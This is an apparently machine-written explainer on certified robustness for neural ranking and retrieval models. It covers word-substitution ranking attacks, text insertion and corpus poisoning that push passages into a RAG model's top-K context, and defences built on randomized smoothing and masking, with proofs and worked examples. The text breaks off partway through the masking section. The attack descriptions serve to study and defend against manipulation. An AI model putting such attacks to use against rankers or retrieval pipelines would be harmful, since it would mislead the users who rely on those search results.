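# Certified robustness guarantees for neural ranking and retrieval models

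## What does it mean to certify a ranking?

A machine-learning model is certifiably robust on a given input if there is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a stated feature of its output. Researchers first developed such proofs for image and text classifiers, which output a single label. In search, the output is a ranked list, and the top few results most need protection because those are the ones people read. A certificate for a ranking is therefore a proof that, for one query, nobody can move a document from below the top K results into the top K by editing its text within the limit. The proofs discussed here mostly concern neural ranking models (rankers, for short), which are neural networks that score each document's relevance to a query so that a search engine can sort documents by score.

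### From a query to a ranked list

*Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes neural search systems as usually working in two stages. First-stage retrieval reduces a collection of millions of documents to a small set of candidates, so it has to use little computation per document. A traditional tool is BM25, a formula that counts the words a document shares with the query, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. The neural alternative is a dense retriever, which turns queries and documents into vectors and retrieves the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. The document vectors don't depend on the query, so a system can compute them in advance.

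In the second stage, reranking, a slower ranker, often built on a pretrained language model such as BERT, takes the query $q$ and one candidate document $d$ as input and outputs a relevance score $f(q,d)$. The system sorts the candidates by that score. Such scores are pointwise, meaning that a document's score depends on the query and the document's own text but not on the other candidates. Editing one document therefore changes only that document's score.

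An invented example makes this concrete. Someone asks how long boiled eggs keep, and the ranker scores five candidates:

| Rank | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food-safety advice on boiled eggs | 0.91 |
| 2 | Recipe site, with storage notes | 0.84 |
| 3 | Forum answer about leftover eggs | 0.78 |
| 4 | Advertisement for an egg storage box | 0.61 |
| 5 | History of egg farming | 0.35 |

Suppose only the top three documents matter, so K = 3. The margin is the score difference between the documents at ranks K and K+1, which here is 0.78 − 0.61 = 0.17. To reach the top three, the seller of storage boxes must raise the advertisement's score by more than 0.17, and the author of the farming history must raise its score by more than 0.43.

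The cut-off at K matters in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model is given the top K retrieved passages before it answers a question. If K is 3, a document at rank 4 has no influence on the answer, but moving up one rank would put it in the model's input.

### What an attacker can do

Web publishers have long manipulated their text to climb the rankings. Older tricks, such as repeating query words, also work against neural rankers, but detection software spots them easily. Neural networks introduced a subtler weakness, because small changes that a human reader would hardly notice can shift their scores a good deal.

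The seller in the example could swap words in the existing advertisement for others of similar meaning. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this as the word-substitution ranking attack. The attacker can't see the model's parameters or scores, only the rank positions in the visible part of the result list, which is roughly what any outsider sees of a commercial search engine. The attack uses those positions to infer which words matter, then replaces some of them with synonyms. The edited document must rank higher than the original and stay above a minimum similarity to it. The attack uses synonyms because misspellings and deleted or reordered words tend to break the grammar, and a spelling or grammar checker can catch them.

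The seller could also insert text, for instance by putting the query at the start of the advertisement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks of this kind alongside word swaps in *RobustMask*. Word swaps are usually measured by Hamming distance, the number of word positions at which two texts of equal length differ. This measure can make a small insertion look like a large change, because adding one word at the front moves every later word along by one position, so nearly all positions may differ. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, counts the same change as one edit.

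The seller could instead leave the advertisement alone and publish a new page. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, and the new text an injected passage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' survey describes attacks that build a few passages so similar to a whole set of queries that a dense retriever returns them repeatedly. The survey also uses the term corpus poisoning for an attack that alters an existing document the first stage had failed to retrieve. The two cases differ for certification because the size of a change can be measured against an altered document's original, but an injected passage has no original.

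### Testing a defence and proving one

Most defences against these attacks are empirical, meaning that their designers have shown they work against particular attacks. Some filter out suspicious documents using word statistics or perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. Others train the ranker on attacked documents so that it learns to score them properly. Liu and colleagues argue in the RobustMask paper that such defences tend to be specific to one scenario. A defence that handles misspellings is typically ineffective against synonyms, and vice versa.

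Testing cannot show that a ranking withstands every allowed edit, because there are too many edits to try. If an attacker can keep each word of a 58-word passage or replace it with one of four synonyms, there are $5^{58}$ possible texts, or about $3.5 \times 10^{40}$. An experiment tests only a few of them, usually those that a known attack finds, and a better attack may find others.

A certified defence bounds the score of every text in the set, not just a sample. If a mathematical argument shows that no text in the set scores above 0.77, the advertisement cannot overtake the forum answer at 0.78, whatever method the attacker uses. Such a certificate rules out every attack within the limit, but its absence does not show that an attack exists, because the bound may be too loose. If the argument shows only that the advertisement scores at most 0.80, its true maximum could still be 0.65.

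### Robustness before neural certificates

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) gave the first formal analysis of ranking robustness in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*. They studied rankers that use a feature vector for each query-document pair, and measured an edit by the length of the change it causes in that vector.

Their first attempt adapted a definition from classification: how small a change is enough to raise a document's score? For a linear ranker, $f(\vec d)=\vec w\cdot\vec d+b$, the answer is useless, because an arbitrarily small nudge along a positive weight already raises the score. A higher score also need not change the ranking. So they turned to pairwise robustness, the smallest change that lets a lower document $d_2$ overtake a higher one $d_1$:

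$$\rho_{pair}(f;\vec d_1,\vec d_2,q)=\min_{\vec v}\|\vec v\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(\vec d_2+\vec v)>f(\vec d_1).$$

For a linear ranker, a change $\vec v$ moves the score by $\vec w\cdot\vec v$, which is never more than $\|\vec w\|\,\|\vec v\|$. It follows that $d_2$ cannot overtake unless

$$\|\vec v\|>\frac{f(\vec d_1)-f(\vec d_2)}{\|\vec w\|}.$$

This is already a small certificate. With a score gap of 0.17 and $\|\vec w\|=0.5$, no change shorter than 0.34 can swap the two documents. The later proofs for neural rankers also compare the gap between two scores with a limit on how far an edit can move one of them.

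Designers add regularization, a penalty on large weights, during training to prevent overfitting. Goren and colleagues concluded that a stronger penalty makes the ranking less likely to change, other things being equal, because it gives a smaller $\|\vec w\|$ and the same edit then moves the score less. However, a smaller norm helps only if the score gaps do not shrink with it. Halving every weight halves $\|\vec w\|$ but also halves every score gap, so all rankings react to edits exactly as before. RankSVM, a linear ranker that learns from pairs of documents, partly meets this condition because its training objective sets a target gap of at least 1 between the better and the worse document of each training pair, whatever the norm.

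The evidence came from a competition in which 52 students rewrote short texts over eight rounds to rank highly for 31 queries, earning bonus marks for success. Goren and colleagues re-ranked these texts with RankSVM and with LambdaMART, a more flexible ranker made of many decision trees. With both rankers, stronger regularization was associated with more stable rankings. The top document changed between consecutive rounds about 40% of the time under RankSVM and about 60% under LambdaMART. They took this as support for a broader conjecture that rankers with lower variance (those that depend less on the particular training data) produce more robust rankings. However, the students were writing for a ranker based on LambdaMART, which may explain part of the difference in stability. The correlation also comes from a single group of writers, so it is evidence about typical edits rather than the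 worst possible edit.

*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared neural rankers with older models on five robustness tasks, one of which used the same competition data. The neural rankers were less robust in most cases, though some were more robust on two of the five tasks. The linear argument also does not transfer directly to them, because a network that reads words has no single weight vector whose length bounds the effect of an edit, and the natural unit of change is a word rather than a distance between feature vectors.

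### Certified top-K robustness

The definition now in use comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, who built the first certified defence for neural rankers, CertDR, by averaging scores over random synonym swaps. Let $d=(w_1,\dots,w_M)$ be a document of $M$ words, and let each word $w$ have a fixed set $S_w$ of permitted synonyms that includes $w$ itself. An attacker may change at most a share $\delta$ of the words, which gives the set of allowed edited documents

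$$S_d=\{d'=(w'_1,\dots,w'_M):\ \|d'-d\|_0\le\delta M,\ \ w'_m\in S_{w_m}\},$$

where $\|d'-d\|_0$ is the Hamming distance. Let $L_q$ be the ranked list for query $q$, and $L_q[K+1:]$ the part of it below rank K. The ranker $f$ is certified top-K robust on this list if

$$\mathrm{Rank}_{L_q}\big(f(q,d')\big)>K\quad\text{for all } d\in L_q[K+1:]\ \text{and all } d'\in S_d.$$

The condition means that every document below rank K stays below rank K after any allowed edit to it. For the five egg passages with K = 3, this has to hold for every allowed version of the advertisement and every allowed version of the farming history.

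With pointwise scores the condition becomes simpler. The top K documents keep their scores, so an edited document stays out exactly when it scores below the document at rank K (ties aside):

$$\max_{d\in L_q[K+1:]}\ \max_{d'\in S_d} f(q,d')<f(q,d_K).$$

This also covers attackers who work together. If no lower document can pass 0.78 on its own, editing all of them at once does not help, because no edit raises another document's score or lowers the 0.78 threshold.

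The limit on the attacker specifies how many words may change and which words may replace them. In the certification paper, Wu and colleagues mainly study $\delta=1$, where every word in the document may change, but only to a listed synonym. RobustMask allows any replacement but limits the number of changed words to $R$. Neither guarantee implies the other, because a certificate against synonyms no longer applies if the attacker uses even one word from outside the list, and a certificate for three arbitrary changes does not cover ten synonym swaps.

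The definition places no condition on the order within the top K and does not consider edits to the documents already there. Wu and colleagues justify this by saying that there is no need to attack the user's top results. That is hard to accept in full, because they cite a click-through rate of 36.4% for the first result and 2.2% for the tenth, which gives whoever wrote the tenth result a strong reason to attack. A top-10 certificate does not cover that attack, but a separate certificate with K = 1 would, since the tenth document lies below rank 1.

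The definition also excludes changes to the query, although a misspelled or reworded query can disrupt a ranking too, and documents outside the candidate list. "For all $d$" covers only the candidates that the first stage supplied, which number 100 per query in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A reranker certificate computed on that list does not apply to an injected passage, or to a document that the first stage missed but retrieves after an edit.

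A certificate does not show whether the top results are relevant. A ranker that ignored the text and gave every document a fixed, distinct score would be perfectly robust to edits but useless for search, so papers report ranking quality alongside robustness.

### How researchers measure it

The standard measure of certified robustness is the certified robust query rate (CRQ), the share of test queries whose ranked list receives a top-K certificate:

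$$\mathrm{CRQ}=\frac{\text{number of test queries with a top-}K\text{ certificate}}{\text{number of test queries}}.$$

If the proof is valid, CRQ is a lower estimate of the share of queries that are actually safe within the attack limit, because some safe queries don't get a certificate. A CRQ figure is meaningful only alongside its K, attack limit and ranker. CRQ also differs from an attack's success rate, which in Wu and colleagues' work is the percentage of edited documents that end up ranked higher than before. Moving a document from rank 90 to rank 60 counts as a success by that measure but doesn't violate a top-10 certificate.

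The usual measure of ranking quality is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. MRR@10 counts only the first ten results, so a query with no relevant document among them scores zero. For example, if the first relevant results for three queries are at rank 1, at rank 4 and outside the top ten, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. Many papers also report NDCG@10, which takes all of the first ten results into account and gives more credit to highly relevant ones near the top.

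Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a benchmark that Microsoft built from real queries to its search engine, Bing. The passage version has about 8.84 million passages, averaging 58 words each, and 6,980 development queries. The document version has about 3.21 million web documents, averaging 1,129 words each. An attack limit of 5% is therefore about three words for an average passage and about 56 for an average document.

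TREC DL 2019, from an evaluation campaign run by the US standards institute NIST, takes its documents from the same source but has 200 new queries. Professional assessors graded the results for 43 of these queries on a four-level relevance scale. MS MARCO typically labels only one text per query as relevant, so a ranker gets no credit for placing a good but unlabelled passage first. In the RobustMask paper, Liu and colleagues report that an ordinary BERT ranker has an MRR@10 of 35.2 out of 100 on MS MARCO and 87.1 on TREC DL 2019, so scores from the two collections are not comparable.

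The robustness figures also come from small samples. Wu and colleagues drew 200 queries from each MS MARCO development set, so a CRQ near 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points. TREC DL 2019 has 43 graded queries, so each one changes the rate by 2.3 points.

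## How does averaging over random synonym swaps give a provable bound?

CertDR, Wu and colleagues' certified defence, has to bound the score of every text that an attacker could produce with synonym swaps. There are too many of these texts to check, and no simple formula gives a neural network's highest score on a set of texts, so CertDR changes the ranker to score a document by averaging the network's scores over many randomly altered copies of it. When an attacker swaps a word, most of the possible copies stay the same, so the average cannot move far. This holds for any network whose scores lie in a fixed range, because the proof relies on the overlap between the two sets of copies and not on how the network works internally.

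### Smoothing with random noise

The general technique, randomized smoothing, became widely known through image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, started from an arbitrary base classifier $f$ and built a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. For an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to output after Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has altered every pixel. Suppose there are two classes and $f$ outputs class $A$ with probability $p_A>\tfrac12$ on the noisy copies. Then $g$ outputs $A$ for every image whose distance from $x$ is less than

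$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $p_A=0.9$ the distance is $1.28\sigma$, and if $p_A=0.99$ it is $2.33\sigma$.

A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies a little, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. The proof uses only one fact about $f$, which is how often it outputs $A$ on the old cloud. Among all classifiers that output $A$ that often, Cohen and colleagues worked out which one outputs $A$ least often on the new cloud. If this worst-case classifier still outputs $A$ more than half the time there, so does $f$.

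Because the argument covers every possible $f$, it works for networks of any size or design, whereas exact verification methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the values that a network's units compute). But nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from random samples, so their guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

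Randomized smoothing does not require Gaussian noise or numerical inputs. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general formulation in which the guarantee depends on a distance between two noise distributions, one around the original input and one around the altered input. Applying this to text requires noise that randomly changes words and a way to measure how much the two resulting distributions of texts overlap.

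### Random synonyms as noise

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used random synonym swaps as the smoothing noise for text classifiers. Earlier certified defences against synonym swaps had tracked the range of possible values through a network layer by layer. That method needs words to enter the network as continuous vectors, so it does not apply to models such as BERT, which split words into smaller pieces. Smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it works for these models too.

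The method uses two sets of words for each word $w$. The synonym set $S_w$ contains the replacements the attacker can use. To build it, Ye and colleagues took GloVe vectors, which are learned from how often words appear near each other in large amounts of text, and adjusted them to push antonyms apart. They then put a word in $S_w$ if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that of $w$. The perturbation set, here $T_w$, contains the words from which the defender draws random replacements. To build this set, they collected every word reachable from $w$ through a chain of synonyms and kept up to $J$ of the words most similar to $w$, with $J = 100$ by default.

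On IMDB film reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier was right 91% of the time on clean text but only 20.1% under one known attack. The smoothed BERT classifier was provably right on 87.35% of reviews, even if an attacker could replace every word with a listed synonym. The method did much worse on Amazon reviews, which have five classes instead of two. Ye and colleagues certified 24.92% of the Amazon reviews with a smaller network, compared with 14.00% for the best earlier method.

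CertDR applies the same noise to rankings. A classifier's noisy copies vote for a class, but a ranker needs a score for each document, so Wu and colleagues average scores instead of counting votes. For a query $q$ and a document $d=(w_1,\dots,w_M)$, the smoothed score is

$$\bar f(q,d)=\mathbb E_{R\sim\Pi_d}\,f(q,R),$$

where $\Pi_d$ produces a random copy $R$ by replacing each word $w_m$ independently with a word drawn uniformly from $T_{w_m}$. The draw can leave a word as it was if the word belongs to its own perturbation set. The smoothed ranker sorts documents by $\bar f$, and the certificate applies to the resulting list, which may differ from the base ranker's list.

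### Why the smoothed score cannot jump

Suppose "keep" is the only word with synonyms in the advertisement for an egg storage box, and its perturbation set contains ten words, "keep" itself and nine synonyms such as "store" and "preserve". The smoothed score is then the mean score of ten versions of the advertisement. If that mean is 0.30, the ten scores add up to 3.0.

Now the seller replaces "keep" with "store". The perturbation set of "store" also has ten members, nine of which are in the set for "keep" too. The new smoothed score is a mean over ten versions, and nine of them also counted towards the old score. The scores of those nine add up to at most 3.0, because no score is negative. The one new version scores at most 1, so the total is at most 4.0 and the new smoothed score is at most 0.40.

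The general proof is the same count with more words. Let $T_d$ be the set of all copies that can be drawn from $d$, and $T_{d'}$ the corresponding set for an edited document $d'$. Suppose both sets contain $N$ texts. Then

$$\bar f(q,d')=\frac1N\Bigg[\sum_{R\in T_d\cap T_{d'}}f(q,R)+\sum_{R\in T_{d'}\setminus T_d}f(q,R)\Bigg]\le \bar f(q,d)+1-\frac{|T_d\cap T_{d'}|}{N}.$$

The first sum is at most $N\bar f(q,d)$, since it leaves out some of the nonnegative scores in the original average. Every score in the second sum is at most 1, so that sum is at most the number of texts in it.

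It remains to find the smallest share of copies that $d$ and any permitted $d'$ can have in common. A copy belongs to both sets only if, at every position, its word belongs to both perturbation sets. The shared fraction is therefore a product over positions, and a position that the attacker leaves alone contributes a factor of 1. For a word that the attacker does change, the worst permitted synonym gives the overlap

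$$o_w=\min_{w'\in S_w}\frac{|T_w\cap T_{w'}|}{|T_w|}.$$

An attacker who may change $E=\delta M$ words does the most damage by changing the $E$ words with the smallest overlaps. If those words are $w_{i_1},\dots,w_{i_E}$, then

$$o_d=1-\prod_{j=1}^{E}o_{w_{i_j}}$$

is the largest share of copies that an edit can replace with new ones. The notation is slightly awkward, because a large $o_w$ is good for the defender and a large $o_d$ is bad. Wu and colleagues' theorem follows:

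$$\max_{d'\in S_d}\bar f(q,d')\le\min\big(\bar f(q,d)+o_d,\;1\big).$$

The maximum covers every edited text within the limit, but the right-hand side depends only on the original document and the synonym table, so the defender never has to score an edited text.

Wu and colleagues give a longer proof of this result. They use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to find the function with values between 0 and 1 that has the observed average on $d$ and the highest possible average on $d'$. The bound is then the minimum over $\lambda\ge0$ of $\lambda p+o_d+(1-o_d)(1-\lambda)_+$, where $p=\bar f(q,d)$ and $(a)_+$ is the larger of $a$ and 0. This expression equals $p+o_d$ at $\lambda=1$ and 1 at $\lambda=0$, and its minimum is the smaller of the two. They write an equals sign where they exchange a maximum with a minimum, although in general the exchange justifies only "at most". The result still holds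 because an upper bound needs only "at most".

They also say that Ye and colleagues did not provide the upper bound, but Ye and colleagues state both bounds, prove the lower one and note that the upper one follows similarly. Applying the lower bound to $1-f$ gives the upper bound immediately. The proof by Ye and colleagues also already allows any function with values between 0 and 1, so the step from votes to relevance scores is short. CertDR's main theoretical addition is the treatment of a whole ranked list.

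### How quickly the bound weakens

Because $o_d$ is one minus the product of the words' overlaps, it rises quickly with the number of words whose overlap is below 1. Five words with an overlap of 0.9 give $o_d=1-0.9^5\approx0.41$. If all 58 words of an average MS MARCO passage had an overlap of 0.95, $o_d$ would also be about 0.95, and almost no margin could exceed it.

To keep $o_d$ at 0.41 when every word may change, the geometric mean of the overlaps must be about 0.991 for a 58-word passage and about 0.9995 for a 1,129-word document. Many words make this easier to achieve because their overlap is exactly 1. These include words with no synonyms and, in Ye and colleagues' construction, words whose whole chain of synonyms fits into the perturbation set, since every word in that chain then has the same perturbation set.

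Larger perturbation sets usually overlap more, which lowers $o_d$. The price is that the random copies stray further from the original text. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off on IMDB with a small convolutional network:

| Perturbation set size $J$ | Accuracy on clean text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
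| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At $J=1{,}000$ the two columns are almost equal, so nearly every correct answer is certified. But the classifier is right far less often, because the random swaps replace words in the reviews with only distantly related ones.

### From one document to the whole list

To certify the top K, the defender needs every document below rank K to stay below the score of $d_K$, the document at rank K. By the theorem, this is guaranteed if

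$$\max_{d\in L_q[K+1:]}\big(\bar f(q,d)+o_d\big)<\bar f(q,d_K),$$

where $L_q$ now stands for the list sorted by smoothed scores. Wu and colleagues simplify the condition. No document below rank K has a higher smoothed score than $d_{K+1}$, and none has a larger $o_d$ than the maximum over those documents, so it is enough that

$$\Delta L_q=\underbrace{\bar f(q,d_K)-\bar f(q,d_{K+1})}_{\text{margin}}-\max_{d\in L_q[K+1:]}o_d>0.$$

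The margin has to exceed the largest $o_d$ of any document below rank K. For classifiers, Ye and colleagues needed a margin of more than twice the corresponding quantity, because one edit to a review can both lower the score of the right class and raise that of a wrong class. In ranking, an edit to a lower-ranked document can change that document's score but not the score of $d_K$.

The simplification loses some certificates because the highest score and the largest $o_d$ may belong to different documents. Suppose the five egg passages have the smoothed scores given earlier, with 0.78 at rank 3, 0.61 for the advertisement and 0.35 for the history of egg farming. Let $o_d$ be 0.05 for the advertisement and 0.30 for the history. Checked separately, the two documents can reach at most 0.66 and 0.65, both below 0.78, so the top three are safe. The simplified test fails to certify them because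 the margin of 0.17 is smaller than 0.30. A single long document near the bottom of the list, with many swappable words and no real chance of reaching the top, can therefore prevent the whole query from being certified.

### The allowance for sampling

With ten choices for each of 58 words, a document has $10^{58}$ possible copies, which is too many to score, so Wu and colleagues estimate the smoothed score by averaging the scores of 1,000 random copies. They require 95% confidence before accepting that $\Delta L_q$ is positive, and they report and account for an estimation error of 0.086.

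That figure follows from a formula in Ye and colleagues' appendix. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the mean of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its expectation: the chance of an error larger than $t$ in a given direction is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The test can go wrong if the sample overestimates the score at rank K or underestimates the score at rank K+1. To keep the combined chance of these two errors below $\alpha$, each estimate needs an allowance of

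$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $n=1{,}000$, $t$ is about 0.043. The margin is a difference between two estimates, so the total allowance is $2t\approx0.086$. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 samples and 99% confidence, which gives a total allowance of about 0.046 for two classes.

For example, suppose the estimated smoothed scores at ranks K and K+1 are 0.80 and 0.30, a margin of 0.50. Suppose also that the most vulnerable document below rank K has five swappable words, each with an overlap of 0.9, and that all its other words have an overlap of 1.

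| Words with overlap 0.9 | Largest $o_d$ | Margin minus $o_d$ | After the 0.086 allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.090 | 0.004 (passes) |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.031 | −0.055 (fails) |
| 7 | 0.522 | −0.022 | −0.108 (fails) |

The query is barely certified with five such words and is not certified with six. The six-word failure comes from sampling error, and about 7,500 samples per document would be enough to pass. With seven words, even exact scores would fail the test, so more samples would not help.

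The allowance of 0.086 is also somewhat too small, because it covers errors in only two scores and assumes the defender already knows which documents are at ranks K and K+1. In practice, the defender also estimates this order from sampled scores, so a document with a slightly lower estimate than $d_{K+1}$ may have a higher exact score. Covering errors in either direction for all 100 candidates requires replacing $\ln 2$ in the formula with $\ln 200$, which raises the allowance to about 0.13. The five-word example would then fail with 1,000 samples and pass with a little over 2,000. More sampling therefore easily fixes the problem, but a certificate that passes by only a few thousandths with the smaller allowance does not have the stated 95% confidence.

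The 95% confidence level applies to each query separately, so a test on 200 queries could produce up to ten wrong certificates on average. The real number is probably lower because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The certificate also applies to the exact smoothed ranker, whereas a search engine would have to rank by sampled scores. If an edit brings two exact scores very close together, sampling error could still put them in the wrong order.

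### What the proof assumes

The proof requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, because a single new copy with an unlimited score could raise the average by any amount. Wu and colleagues therefore pass the ranker's output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into that range. The sigmoid preserves the order of the original scores but can make the margin between them much smaller. For example, raw scores of 4 and 3 become about 0.982 and 0.953, a difference of only 0.03. The margin therefore depends partly on how the designer scales the scores.

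The perturbation sets of a word and its synonyms must also be equally large. Suppose that the set for "keep" contains only "keep" and "store", while the set for "store" contains "keep", "store", "hold" and "preserve". The formula divides the number of shared words, two, by the size of the set for "keep", also two, and gives an overlap of 1, which would mean that the swap cannot change the smoothed score. But if a ranker scores 0 on the two shared words and 1 on the other two, replacing "keep" with "store" raises the smoothed score from 0 to 0.5.

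Ye and colleagues' construction guarantees equal set sizes, because synonyms belong to the same chain and so share the same pool of replacement words. Wu and colleagues describe taking the $J$ nearest neighbours from the synonym set $S_w$ itself. Synonym sets can differ in size, so if some have fewer than $J$ words, the sizes may not be equal. Wu and colleagues also describe their synonym dictionary as a network, so their implementation may well use Ye and colleagues' chains, but they don't specify this. The theorem is correct either way because it assumes equal sizes, but it is unclear whether every certificate computed with the method meets that assumption. Dividing by the larger of the two set sizes would make the bound valid even when the sizes differ.

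The defender must know the attacker's synonym table, because $o_w$ is a minimum over $S_w$. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this assumption unrealistic and mask words at random instead of swapping in synonyms, which requires no table.

Finally, the bound holds only if the query stays the same, because the smoothed score averages over changes to the document alone. Wu and colleagues leave attacks on the query to future work.

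### Is the bound as good as it can be?

Wu and colleagues also prove a tightness theorem. For any ranker $f$ and document $d$, there is another ranker $f_*$ that gives $d$ the same smoothed score and for which some permitted edit reaches the bound exactly:

$$\bar f_*(q,d)=\bar f(q,d),\qquad \max_{d'\in S_d}\bar f_*(q,d')=\min\big(\bar f_*(q,d)+o_d,\,1\big).$$

A defender who knows only the smoothed score of the original document cannot tell $f$ from $f_*$, so no valid proof from that score alone can give a lower ceiling.

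The theorem holds, but its printed proof contains an error. The proof has to construct $f_*$ explicitly. Let $p=\bar f(q,d)$, and let $d^*$ be the edited document that shares the fewest copies with $d$. A fraction $1-o_d$ of the copies of $d$ are also copies of $d^*$. There are two cases, depending on whether the shared copies can account for all of $p$.

If $p\le1-o_d$, choose a set $U$ of shared copies that contains a fraction $p$ of all copies of $d$. Let $f_*$ be 1 on $U$ and on every copy that only $d^*$ has, and 0 elsewhere. Then $d$ has a smoothed score of $p$ and $d^*$ has $p+o_d$, as required. The published proof instead sets $f_*$ to 1 on $U$ and on all copies of $d^*$. With $p=0.30$ and $o_d=0.41$, the published choice gives the original document $d$ a smoothed score of 0.59 instead of 0.30, and the edited document $d^*$ a score of 1 instead of 0.71.

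If $p>1-o_d$, the shared copies alone cannot give $d$ a smoothed score of $p$. Let $f_*$ be 1 on all copies of $d^*$ and on a set $U$ of copies that only $d$ has, with share $p-(1-o_d)$. The smoothed score is then $p$ for $d$ and 1 for $d^*$. The published proof instead uses the ranker from the case $p\le1-o_d$ and requires $U$ to be a share $p$ of the copies and to lie entirely among the shared ones. This is impossible because, with $p=0.80$ and $o_d=0.41$ for example, 80% of the copies would have to fit into a shared part of 59%.

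So the two rankers are swapped, and the case $p>1-o_d$ also needs a different $U$. Both online versions of Wu and colleagues' paper contain the same formulas, so a conversion fault in one version did not cause the error. Ye and colleagues' proof for classifiers has the correct sets for the runner-up class, which corresponds to the rising document, but it misprints a union as an intersection for the top class. Neither error affects the certificates, which rely on the upper bound and not on the tightness theorem.

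This tightness means that one cannot prove a better bound from a single average, but the bound may still be inaccurate for a trained network. The worst-case ranker $f_*$ gives the highest possible score to every copy that the edit introduces, while it may give 0 to nearly identical copies of the original. A ranker trained to judge relevance is unlikely to do this. Cohen and colleagues proved a similar tightness result for Gaussian noise, where the worst case is a linear classifier, so their method gives the exact distance to the nearest successful attack on such a classifier. CertDR's worst case does not correspond to a similarly natural ranker.

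Knowing more about the ranker would lower the ceiling. If one could prove that no text within the attacker's reach scores above 0.7 for the query, each new copy would add at most 0.7 instead of 1, and the bound would become $\bar f(q,d)+0.7\,o_d$. In the five-word example, the lower document's ceiling would fall from 0.71 to 0.59. But random copies of the original document cannot prove this, because the proof must cover unseen copies of edited documents. The tightness theorem applies to one document at a time. It does not extend to the simplified test for the whole list, which can fail even when each document would pass a separate check.

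### Training the ranker to read altered text

The certificate is valid however the base ranker was trained, but the smoothed ranker's usefulness depends largely on that training. A ranker trained only on normal text may score randomly altered copies of a document erratically. The average of those scores is then a poor measure of the original document's relevance, and the margin between relevant and irrelevant documents can shrink.

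Wu and colleagues therefore train the base ranker on random copies as well. For each training query they take a relevant document $d^+$ and an irrelevant one $d^-$, and replace the words of both at random in the same way as for smoothing. The ranker then learns to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\;1-f(q,d^+_{\text{noised}})+f(q,d^-_{\text{noised}})\big).$$

This loss reaches zero only when the altered relevant document scores at least 1 more than the altered irrelevant one. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the two must be exactly 1 and 0, so training always rewards a wider gap. This suits the certificate, which depends on the margin. However, the loss separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, while the certificate depends on the gap between the documents at ranks K and K+1, which may both be irrelevant.

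During training, the method draws copies at random rather than searching for attacks. The worst possible edit enters the bound only through $o_d$, which depends on the synonym table and not on the ranker's weights, so training can raise the margin but cannot change $o_d$. In Wu and colleagues' test on MS MARCO documents, smoothing an ordinarily trained BERT ranker cut its MRR@10 from 0.44 to 0.23, and training on random copies raised it to 0.36.

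## Can the guarantee hold when the attacker's word list is unknown?

CertDR's bound covers only swaps from a synonym table that the defender already has. A defender without such a table can hide words at random instead of swapping them. If each random copy of a document shows only a few of its words and the attacker's edit is small, many copies will hide every word the attacker changed. Those copies are the same whatever the attacker wrote. The bound therefore depends on how many words the attacker changes but not on what replaces them, so it also covers misspellings, invented words and words with a different meaning.

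### From hidden pixels to hidden words

The idea comes from image classification. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) addresses attackers who can change a limited number of pixels arbitrarily. Its method, randomized ablation, keeps $k$ randomly chosen pixels of an image and replaces the rest with a null symbol. A base classifier trained on such images labels many randomly ablated copies, and the method returns the most frequent label. The null symbol must differ from every colour, because even a black pixel carries information about the image. For greyscale images, Levine and Feizi therefore encoded a pixel of brightness $s$ as the pair $(s,1-s)$ and a missing pixel as $(0,0)$.

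On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, a classifier given only 45 of the pixels was right about 97% of the time. For more than half of the images, no change to 8 pixels could change the classifier's correct answer. With 5 visible pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%. On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, the median guarantee covered changes to 16 pixels, compared with 1 pixel for a contemporary method that added random noise instead of hiding pixels.

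Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted this to text classifiers and called their method RanMASK. It replaces a fixed share of the words, called the masking rate, with a mask symbol. BERT and similar models already have some practice reading texts with this symbol because they learn to guess masked words in pretraining.

How many words a classifier can do without depends on the task. On AG News, where the classifier sorts news items by topic, Zeng and colleagues got 96.2% of the labels right with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST2, where it labels short film-review sentences as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, and at 90% they could not train a usable classifier. The sentiment of a sentence often depends on one or two words,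 and a high masking rate usually hides them. A passage's relevance to a query may also depend on a few words, so it isn't obvious that a ranker can tolerate heavy masking.

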